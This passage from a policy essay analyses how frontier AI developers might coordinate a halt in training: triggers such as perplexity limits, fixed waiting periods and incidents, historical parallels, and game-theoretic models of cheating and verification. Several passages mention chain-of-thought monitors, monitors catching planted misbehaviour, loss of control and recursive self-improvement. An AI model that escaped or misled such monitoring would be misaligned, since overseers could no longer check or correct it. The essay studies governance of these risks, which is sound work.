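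Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A more recent model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these scores are natural logarithms, the whole improvement from 0.99 to 0.76 is a fall from about 2.7 equally likely tokens to 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

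The best argument for Pachocki's limit on perplexity is that it could stop a developer before it reached abilities nobody had predicted, whereas evaluators can test only for dangers somebody has thought of. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the systems that monitor chains of thought. This is more useful than a threshold alone because it gives members both a cause for halting and a condition for ending the halt.

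Pachocki himself named four difficulties with perplexity. The most important for a coalition is that developers' scores are hard to compare, because developers test on different text and train on different mixtures of data. OpenAI measured its published scores on internal code, which rivals cannot normally see.

Companies also split text into tokens differently, which can change a score even when two models predict equally well. Suppose two models give a passage the same overall probability, so each has a total loss (the sum of the negative logarithms) of 80. If one company's system splits the passage into 100 tokens, its log-perplexity is 80/100, or 0.80. If the other's splits it into 80 tokens, its log-perplexity is 80/80, or 1.00. A common limit of 0.80 would stop the first company while the second was still 0.20 away from the limit. Dividing the loss by the number of bytes in the passage,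 which is the same for both, would remove this discrepancy.

Microsoft was able to compare its model fairly with OpenAI's because it uses the same tokenizer and had permission to test on OpenAI's data. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, who reported a score of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman called this a special case and suggested that other companies would need different test data and might need to report loss per byte. A public test set would make comparison easier, but a developer could train on it and inflate its score.

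Pachocki also cautions that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about, and that nobody knows how low it can go, because some text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach that floor, a smaller improvement will mean a larger leap in ability, so a coalition couldn't space its limits evenly and expect equal steps in capability. Perplexity also doesn't capture progress made after pretraining. Zvi noticed that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, a model almost three years older, although reasoning methods had made GPT-5.2 far more capable. If a perplexity limit had been the only rule, OpenAI could have made nearly all of that progress without approaching the limit.

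These problems don't defeat Pachocki's proposal, because he asks for "perplexity and other measurements", but the other measurements would have to track the progress that perplexity misses, and the developers haven't agreed on those either. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit and no date.

### A fixed wait

Amodei's November essay contains a cause that requires no evidence of danger. It is one of five principles for American legislation, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe in detail. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

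1. **Risk assessment.** Developers assess a frontier model's risks when they start to train it and when their staff start to use it, as well as before release. They also report serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers in areas such as biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. Regulators can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
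3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators employee-like access.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** Developers wait before they use a much more capable model to improve the next generation.
5. **Pacing.** Regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability levels without safety measures to match.

The pacing rule is a capability threshold much like OpenAI's. Amodei prefers it to a cap on computing power and would let a qualified agency such as CAISI set the levels, but he proposes no levels himself. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they followed the rules.

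The waiting period would initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. During that time the developer could use the new model for safety work but not to make future frontier models more capable. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding, but still allow the more ordinary help AI already gives engineers. The delay would give people time to examine each model before it helps build the next one.

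Nobody has to prove that a particular model is dangerous, so a developer can accept the wait without admitting anything about its product, which should make agreement easier. But the rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", and somebody has to decide which models qualify. If a developer finished a slightly better model every month, it could claim that none was a significant advance on the last, even if the twelfth was far ahead of the first. The coalition could avoid this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a wait.

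### An incident

An incident can persuade people whom a test score would not. After the Hugging Face attack, Amodei argued that every frontier developer should act as if the attack had happened to them. A coalition could make this a rule by requiring that, after a serious incident at one member, all members stop certain work until they know whether their own systems could cause a similar one.

"Serious" is difficult to define. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed framework, compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed that law, officials still had not settled on a definition of the incidents companies must report.

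A definition that depended on harm would have excluded the Hugging Face attack, the event Amodei cites, which he acknowledges hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. A definition that included near misses would have covered the attack, but it might also have covered the less severe incidents at other developers, including Anthropic, and halted the industry several times in one year.

An incident also comes late, because members would learn that a capability was dangerous only after a model or a person had used it. They might not realise at once which company's model was responsible.

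### When a rival already sells the danger

Suppose that Company A finishes a model that gives novices real help with making a dangerous pathogen. Company B released a model months ago that gives much the same help. Both belong to a coalition. The four causes lead to quite different results:

| Cause | Does it apply? | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| Failed test | Yes, to both companies | A's training and release, and public access to B's model |
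| Capability threshold | Yes, unless safeguards are ready | Any model without adequate safeguards |
| Fixed wait | Only if A's model is significantly more capable | A's use of the model to build its successor, but not its release |
| Incident | Not until someone misuses a model and others find out | Whatever the members agreed in advance |

Under coordinated pausing, B's model should have failed an evaluation months ago, and A should have stopped similar work then. But if B has published the weights, it cannot restrict access to them, which is why Alaga and Schuett say that participating developers should not publish the weights of frontier models. OpenAI's monitorability test might miss this danger, because a model can write out its reasoning openly and honestly while it teaches somebody to make a pathogen. The coalition would need one of the "other evaluations" to catch it.

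Companies A and B may both resist by appealing to marginal risk, the extra harm a release causes compared with what would happen without it. A can argue that its model adds no risk, because anyone who wants this help can get it from B. If the coalition then asks B to withdraw its model, B can argue that withdrawal would achieve nothing once A's model is out.

A hypothetical example shows why it is a mistake to count only the risk each model adds. Suppose two companies each offer a model, and ten people a year would use either one for an attack, switching to the other if their first choice disappeared. There would be ten attempts whether one or both models were available, so the added risk of each model is zero. If both companies withheld their models, there would be none. Under a rule that counts only added risk, neither company is responsible for ten attempts that the two could prevent together.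 The philosopher Derek Parfit made the general point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act which makes no difference by itself can still be wrong as part of a set of acts that together cause harm.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it first judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Such a clause is sometimes justified. If one developer had published its model's weights and nobody could recall them, another would protect no one by withholding an equivalent model. A coalition could therefore let members cite a rival's release only when nobody can reverse it. For all other models, the coalition would have to consider what would happen if every member held back.

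### What a halt is for

A halt can give researchers time. Amodei wants developers to use the extra time to study current models, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI can go wrong. A halt for this purpose should end when safety methods have caught up with the models.

A halt can also serve a country's interests. In September Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would allow safety work without sacrificing the United States' lead. An American official who cared mainly about that lead would want to resume as soon as a Chinese developer came close, even if the safety work was unfinished. Amodei estimated the lead at six to twelve months, so a halt of this kind could last a year at most. The more American supporters emphasise the lead, the more easily Chinese readers can believe the *Global Times* charge that the plan is meant to preserve American dominance.

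Others think a halt should let the public decide what it wants. Amodei mentions this as a benefit of pacing, but OpenAI gives it more weight. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one that reliably does what they intend, if it were vastly beyond their understanding. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that monitoring and alignment should limit progress in the immediate term, but that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. OpenAI's purpose for a halt would therefore change over time, and technical success alone would not lift the later limits.

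The most demanding purpose is to prevent superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty for this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need the coalition's approval and monitoring. These limits are strict enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese developer released with open weights in January 2025 and which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

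The treaty would also ban research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10^23 in three years. Without the ban, a developer could then build that model well within the coalition's limit.

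Scher and colleagues argue that the halt has to begin before anyone trains a model with dangerous capabilities, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire them. Their conditions for ending it might include years of successful alignment research, a consensus that the resulting methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. They expect the halt might last decades.

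A permanent ban needs no exit condition. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### Agreeing to stop and disagreeing about when to start

Suppose four members of a coalition halt training because their newest models have become too hard to monitor. Six months later, researchers build a monitor that catches most of the misbehaviour they plant in tests.

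The member that wanted time for research is ready to resume. The member that cares about its country's lead wanted to resume two months ago, when a foreign developer caught up. The member that wanted public deliberation thinks it is too early to resume because the legislature hasn't voted. The member that wants proof of safety points out that the monitor has no track record on more capable models. All four agreed that the halt should begin, and each can now accuse another of bad faith even though nobody has broken a written term.

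Even developers that all want a halt to allow time for research may differ on how much evidence of safety is enough, and those with a finished model waiting will probably be satisfied sooner. Altman and Brockman admit that shared standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment". Alaga and Schuett say the same of the decision to resume, and add that whoever makes it will probably need discretion. A coalition therefore has to choose both a safety standard and someone to judge whether it has been met.

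### The argument over pacing

Disagreement about purpose explains much of the hostility to Amodei's plan from people at least as worried as he is. He objects that a pause might let authoritarian states pull ahead and would delay great benefits. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. On this view, every month of delay means more deaths. He is also confident that companies can build AI safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

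Zvi objects mainly to this confidence about safety. In his view, Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why Anthropic would notice if it couldn't. Zvi supports several of the five principles but doubts they will change much without better enforcement. A company trying to evade the rules could satisfy the law with a risk assessment that revealed very little, and the largest developers already test their models before release.

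Zvi has identified a gap in the plan. "We would stop if we believed otherwise" is a condition for halting development, and like any other such condition, it needs a test of whether it has been met. Without one, outsiders have to trust that Anthropic would recognise and accept evidence against its own business.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks slowing down is the wrong aim. He compares the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50, when the driver should stop. After the November essay, he said 85 would have been more accurate. He also argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whether or not its rivals do the same.

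Häggström supports his revised figure with a calculation. Anthropic is trying out a waiting period of only 14 days, so if six more generations of Claude remained before the company lost the power to stop its AI, the waits would add up to 84 days. Under the law that Amodei wants, six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 360 to 540 days, which overlaps with the "extra year or two" he asked for in September. Both sums assume that nothing else advances during the waits, as Häggström notes of his own. Since people and older models would keep working, the real delay would be shorter.

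The metaphor shows what the two men disagree about. Slowing down helps a driver who can see the edge in time to brake, and Amodei is relying on evaluators and regulators to see it. Häggström assumes nobody can. Pachocki's admission that OpenAI may not be testing for the next set of capabilities supports Häggström on this point. Amodei's best reply is that models in 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. If the same is true of today's models, researchers might run out of useful things to learn during a very long halt. Scher and colleagues would answer that this risk is much smaller than the risk of training something nobody can control.

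A coalition could include people on both sides if it only had to agree on a short halt. Amodei would see the halt as part of pacing, and Häggström would see it as a start.

### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

In the 1970s, biologists managed to agree on why to halt, what the halt was for and how it would end. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses, or genes for antibiotic resistance, might escape from a laboratory and infect people.

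In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new abilities to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The signatories asked for the delay to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or developed adequate ways to keep the molecules from spreading. They also called for an international meeting early the following year.

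About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. For riskier work, researchers would use more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The participants still ruled out a few of the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the approach into detailed guidelines for the researchers it funded.

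By most accounts scientists widely respected the moratorium, though it had no legal force. Its terms were a large part of the reason. The signatories named the experiments, so a biologist could tell whether a project fell under the request. The purpose was to keep dangerous organisms inside laboratories, so better containment would allow the experiments to resume. The Asilomar meeting gave everyone a date on which to reconsider, which mattered because even the signatories came to disagree. James Watson signed the letter but argued at the meeting for ending the moratorium.

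The organisers also kept the purpose narrow by leaving biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. A conference that had to settle those questions might never have ended the halt. Outsiders didn't necessarily accept that limit. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own temporary moratorium on some of the work at Harvard and MIT, because local politicians thought residents should have a say in it.

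AI developers would find this harder to copy. Most of the biologists had no product to sell, and they could postpone the particular experiments that posed the hazard while they did other research. A frontier model's dangerous abilities usually come from the same general training that makes it valuable. Still, a coalition could follow the biologists in specifying which work stops, tying the end of the halt directly to the hazard, and setting a date to meet again.

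### Libya in 2011

The governments that intervened in Libya agreed on the cause for intervention but did not settle its purpose. In March 2011, Muammar Gaddafi's forces were approaching the rebel city of Benghazi, and many governments feared a massacre. On 17 March, the United Nations Security Council authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, but ruled out a foreign occupation. Ten members, including South Africa, voted for the resolution. Russia and China, which could have vetoed it, abstained, as did India, Brazil and Germany.

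Air strikes began two days later and stopped the advance. The governments then had to decide what protection required. In April, NATO's foreign ministers set three conditions for ending the operation: attacks on civilians had to stop, Gaddafi's forces had to return to their bases, and aid had to get through. At almost the same time, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France wrote in a joint newspaper article that NATO should continue operating as long as Gaddafi remained in power.

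They argued that civilians would never be safe under Gaddafi. That may have been true, but he could have met the earlier condition for ending the campaign and stayed in power, whereas the new one required him to leave. The African Union proposed a ceasefire and negotiations. Gaddafi's government accepted the plan, but the rebels rejected it because it did not remove him. The air campaign continued until October, when rebel fighters killed him.

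Russia, China and South Africa complained that NATO had used a mandate to protect civilians in Libya to change the government. The Security Council's resolution had no expiry date, so they could not end the mandate without a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. Russia and China could still veto new resolutions, and in October 2011 they vetoed one that condemned the Syrian government's violence. Russia's ambassador cited Libya in explaining his country's vote.

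A coalition of AI developers could face a similar danger if its members halt to fix a monitoring problem and some of them then insist that the halt continue until society has decided how capable AI should become. Those members might have good reasons, but the members who had agreed only to the repair would feel deceived and would be slower to join the next halt, even if its cause were more urgent.

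### Agreement without a shared theory

People can sometimes act together without agreeing on their reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), explained how judges and citizens settle particular questions while still disagreeing about fundamental ones. Some people want to protect an endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, and others because the species might be a source of medicines. They can support the same law without deciding who is right. Sunstein thought such agreements let people with different convictions live together and respect one another.

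Scher and colleagues hope that people will support a halt for different reasons. They want one because they fear that a superintelligent AI would take control from people, but they say that others may support it because they fear unemployment, misuse of AI or instability among states. A coalition whose members all had to share one reason would be much smaller.

Such an agreement is enough to begin a halt, because the members need only agree that a certain event has happened and that they should stop. In Sunstein's example, the protection of the species can continue indefinitely, so its supporters may never have to compare their reasons. But a temporary halt is meant to end, and once one member thinks the halt has served its own purpose for joining, the members will disagree over the reasons they had set aside.

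The members can postpone that dispute by agreeing on a concrete condition for ending the halt. They might require a monitor to catch a certain share of planted misbehaviour, with an outside auditor running the test, and let each member decide privately why that result matters. Berg's colleagues did something similar with containment. This works only if the test matters for every member's purpose, and a member that wants a public vote has no reason to accept a monitor's score instead.

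Adding conditions to satisfy every member would make the halt harder to end. Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders might also want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power before they lift restrictions. Each addition could attract supporters at the start, but a developer that expects to resume within months would be unwise to sign an agreement whose end depends on solving unemployment.

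The members also need to decide what happens if they cannot agree. If lifting a halt requires a unanimous vote, the most cautious member can prolong it, whereas if renewing it requires one, the most impatient member can end it. Under the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, developers can go ahead with a release if the government's evaluator has not finished by a deadline. Amodei's waiting period also ends unless an agency extends it, and the agency would need some idea of what the extra time was for.

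A fixed term of a few months, renewable by majority vote, probably suits a coalition whose members have different purposes. They all know the end date when they agree to start, and no single member can prolong the halt or cut it short. They would have to compare their reasons again at each renewal, so they might extend the halt once or twice but are unlikely to continue it for years. A halt as long as Scher and colleagues want would need members who all believe that superintelligence is too dangerous to build until somebody has shown how to do it safely.

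## The incentive to break a shared halt and the means of checking it

Suppose several developers agree to stop pretraining for three months, and also agree on the reason for the halt and the test that will end it. No court enforces the agreement, and any member could start a training run that its rivals would not notice for weeks. The members may still comply out of self-interest alone, but only if a secret run would gain them little or the others would notice it soon enough to take the gain away.

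### Two games with different remedies

Axios called the developers' position a classic prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose separately and each does better by breaking an agreement, whatever the other does. The table shows the payoffs for a halt, with the developer's first in each cell and its rival's second. The numbers here and in later examples are illustrative.

| | Rival halts | Rival trains |
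|---|---|---|
| Developer halts | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Developer trains | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival halts, the developer gets 5 by training and 3 by halting. If the rival trains, the developer gets 1 by training and 0 by halting. Both therefore train and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had halted. More trust doesn't help, because even a developer that is certain its rival will halt does better by training.

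Developers that would rather halt together than win alone are in an assurance game, which theorists also call a stag hunt. Rousseau described hunters who can catch a deer only if each stays at his post, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare. To turn the first table into this game, it is enough to swap the payoffs for halting together and for winning alone:

| | Rival halts | Rival trains |
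|---|---|---|
| Developer halts | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| Developer trains | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each developer now does best by matching its rival's choice to halt or train. If a developer thinks its rival will halt with probability p, its expected payoff is 5p from halting and 3p + (1 − p) from training. It does better by halting if p is more than one third. Developers in an assurance game mainly need reliable information about each other, whereas developers in a prisoner's dilemma also need a penalty for cheating.

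Which game a developer is in depends largely on what it expects from winning alone. A developer that thinks it would lose control of its models by racing ahead has little reason to do so, while one that thinks the danger is manageable will focus more on the customers it could win. Fortune (2026) said in June that the leading developers were unlikely to agree on a pause, partly because three of them were approaching stock-market listings. Developers may also be in different games, and one that prefers to win alone can give all the others a reason to race.

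Amodei argues that competition can reward caution, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for practices that burden a company little, but a three-month halt is a far greater burden than publishing a risk report. Investors' reactions are hard to interpret. Anthropic warned them in its share prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Yet its shares rose about 7% on the morning its postponed training run made headlines, according to Tech Trenches, although some index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway.

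Developers prefer a shared halt to a shared race in both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma, so their public support for a joint slowdown can't show which game they are in. Better evidence would be whether a developer continues when it has good reason to believe that its rivals have stopped and expects no penalty for continuing, but by early December 2026 there had been no shared halt to provide it. The developers' requests are weaker evidence. In June Anthropic asked for a way to verify that others had stopped, which could be enough in an assurance game. By November Amodei wanted regulators who could block training, which makes more sense if some developers would cheat even when they knew the others were complying, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

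In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield identified five things that make developers more likely to cooperate. One is trust that the others will cooperate. The rest correspond to the four payoffs in the tables: a larger benefit from cooperating together, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from cheating, and a worse result if everyone cheats. A coalition can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game by changing the payoffs. In the first table, a fine that reduced the gain from cheating from 5 to 2 would be enough. Askell and her colleagues also recommended correcting false beliefs about rivals, since a developer may race only because it wrongly thinks everyone else is racing.

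### How soon the others would have to notice

When a prisoner's dilemma repeats, the players can threaten to stop cooperating with anyone who cheats. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) lists the usual conditions for this to work: the players are patient, the game goes on indefinitely, and everyone can observe what the others do. The threat can still work if the players take some time to notice a breach, and the payoffs in the first table show how long that delay can be.

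Let T = 5 be the payoff from cheating, R = 3 the payoff from halting together, and P = 1 the payoff when everyone races. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. It is lower if a developer is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Suppose the others notice a breach after k rounds and then race permanently.

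A developer that keeps halting earns R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. One that cheats earns T for k rounds and P from then on, which is worth [T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k]/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that halting is at least as good when:

R ≥ T − (T − P)δ^k

which rearranges to:

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The longer a breach goes unnoticed, the more patient the developers have to be:

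| Rounds before the others notice (k) | Lowest discount factor that sustains the halt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

Suppose each round lasts a month, and a developer is perfectly patient but sees a 10% chance each month that the race will end. Its discount factor is 0.90, so it will keep the halt if the others would notice a breach within six months. If it puts the monthly chance at 25%, the others would have to notice within two months.

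A known end date weakens the threat of losing the other members' cooperation, because little of that cooperation remains in the last weeks of a halt. A fixed three-month halt therefore works better if the members expect to renew it or to need one another's cooperation again.

The threat can also fail if cheating gives a developer a lead so large that the others can no longer catch up or retaliate. Let q be the probability that this happens before the others notice, and suppose the cheater then earns 5 in every later round. The condition becomes (1 − q)δ^k ≥ 0.5. If q is 0.25 and the others take three rounds to notice, the discount factor has to be at least 0.87 instead of 0.79. If q is 0.5 or more, no discount factor below 1 satisfies the condition.

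METR's review of Anthropic suggests how much a developer might now gain from a few months of secret work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the speed, three months of secret work would achieve what used to take six. Outsiders could easily have missed the change, because, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains, it came from unreleased models, including three that finished training between July and October. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the public models alone were consistent with little change in the rate of progress, apart from one jump.

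METR cautioned that its measure, which covers tasks that are easy to check, may exaggerate the real improvement. Its report doesn't show that a three-month lead would be decisive. But a developer acts on its own estimate of q, and if it believes a short lead could settle the race, it will be tempted to cheat even if that belief is wrong. The temptation shrinks if the developer expects to lose control of an AI built in a hurry, because then winning is worth much less than 5.

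### More rivals and better information

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled an AI race without any agreement in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the team's safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins without one, where e is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing to a rival.

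If no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams. Each team's safety level matters only if that team wins. With more teams in the race, each is less likely to win, so it has less reason to give up speed for safety.

If every team knows every capability, the leader can be only as safe as its lead divided by e. If it were any safer, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. With μ and e both set to 1, the average chance of disaster is:

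| Number of teams | No team knows any capabilities | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

In the model, more teams make a disaster more likely, and so, more surprisingly, does better information. This complicates the case for having rivals inspect one another. If inspectors reveal that two developers are nearly equal in capability and the halt then collapses, the race that follows may be more reckless. The result suggests that evaluators should report whether a developer has stopped without revealing how good its AI systems are. It is not an argument against checking a halt, because the model includes no agreement to check.

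Anthropic gave a related reason for removing material from METR's review. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that explaining what drove the acceleration would risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster. He also called the information commercially sensitive and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

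### Why demanding pacts attract few members

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked how many countries would join an environmental treaty that nobody could enforce. He called an agreement self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining, given how the others would respond.

A simple version of his model can describe developers. Suppose that each unit of restraint by any developer adds 1 to every developer's payoff, and that exercising q units subtracts q²/2 from the developer's own payoff. A developer acting alone chooses 1 unit. In a pact of k members, each also counts the benefit to the other members, so each chooses k units.

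In a pact of four, each member chooses 4 units of restraint. A member that leaves cuts its restraint to 1 unit, which saves it 7.5. The three remaining members then cut theirs to 3 units each. Total restraint falls by 6 units, so the leaver loses 6 and is better off leaving. A member that leaves a pact of three saves 4 and loses 4, so it has no reason to leave. With five developers, a pact of three produces 11 units of restraint in total, compared with 5 without a pact and 25 if all five cooperated.

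Barrett found that such agreements can attract many members when cooperation gains little over what they would do anyway, but only a few when it would gain a great deal. The White House Accord, which has six signatories and no duty to halt, fits this pattern, though one case proves little. The result also depends on how the remaining members react when one leaves. In Barrett's model, they reduce their own restraint only as far as suits them, which punishes the departing member only mildly. Barrett later pointed out that the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals restricted trade with non-members, which made staying outside expensive. Governments could similarly deny advanced chips to developers that refused to join a pact.

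### One developer can undo the others' restraint

In Barrett's model, each developer's restraint adds to the total, so three cooperative developers achieve something even if two others refuse. But keeping a dangerous capability out of everyone's reach is a weakest-link problem, where the result depends on whoever does least. The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced the term in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), using the example of an island where each landowner builds a stretch of the sea wall and water comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the rest is.

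If six developers are each 95% likely to withhold a capability, and they decide independently, the chance that all six will withhold it is about 74%. With twenty developers, it is about 36%. A developer that wants the capability withheld has good reason to cooperate, but only until someone publishes the weights of a model that has it.

The leading developers can withhold a capability by themselves only until open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the frontier on average. Amodei estimates that America leads China, where many of the strongest open-weight models come from, by six to twelve months. If open-weight developers do not join them, withholding a finished model may keep its capabilities from the public for only three to twelve months. That could still be worthwhile if software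 companies used the time to fix the security flaws that the model can find.

The lag could also change during a halt. Developers that are behind learn from the leaders' published methods and from the outputs of released models, so withholding both might slow them down. But if the leaders stop training altogether, the others can catch up.

### Promises that depend on what others do

A developer that fears halting alone can promise to halt if the others do. In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark called for a system of this kind in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* reports that Anthropic would slow down or pause only if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. The company thought a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers in several countries, rules for starting and ending it, and someone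 to oversee it. The Nightly's *Anthropic urges AI pause, sees risk of losing control* quotes the company as saying that a pause by a single developer "would change who the front-runner is" but accomplish much less.

The condition protects a developer from the worst payoff in both games, the 0 it gets by halting while its rival trains. That protection may be all a developer needs in an assurance game, but one in a prisoner's dilemma would still be tempted to cheat once the halt began.

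Conditional promises can also lead to deadlock. If every developer promises to halt only after the others have, nobody goes first. One solution is an agreement that takes effect for all its members at once. American states use this method in a compact that would award their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote. The compact takes effect only when the member states together have a majority of the electors, so no state has to change its system alone.

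A halt that takes effect only after certain parties join may never begin. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and thirty years later some of them, including the United States and China, still have not. A coalition of developers would need to name enough parties to make a halt worthwhile, but not so many that one reluctant developer is likely to block it forever.

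Tech Trenches called Anthropic's June offer "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The charge is serious, because a company can make such an offer, gain a reputation for caution and continue training. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* pointed out that developers could not confirm that rivals had stopped, and that there were no agreed thresholds and no body that could call a pause. One sign of sincerity is an effort to make the offer's condition easier to meet. In June Anthropic said it would bring rivals and policymakers together to discuss coordination, and in September it promised to admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals did. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that letting others watch is not the same as slowing down. The objection was fair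 in September, but Anthropic has since postponed a training run without waiting for anyone.

There is also a case for starting with steps that a developer can take regardless of what others do. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) examined fifty older ways of holding people to account and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. They ask developers to start by publishing who in the company can stop a system and who is accountable for letting it go ahead. A company can do this alone because it costs little and reveals no technical secrets. A long halt costs much more, so their examples may not show how one would begin.

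*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a different kind of conditional promise from OpenAI's Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In the race model, this promise reduces enmity, because a team that can share in a rival's success has less reason to overtake it by neglecting safety. If the second team's enmity fell from 1 to 0.5, a leader ahead by 0.3 could raise its safety level from 0.3 to 0.6.

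The clause is weak because OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to qualify. Two companies could both sign such a promise and keep racing if each considered itself the more responsible.

### What evaluators inside a company can see

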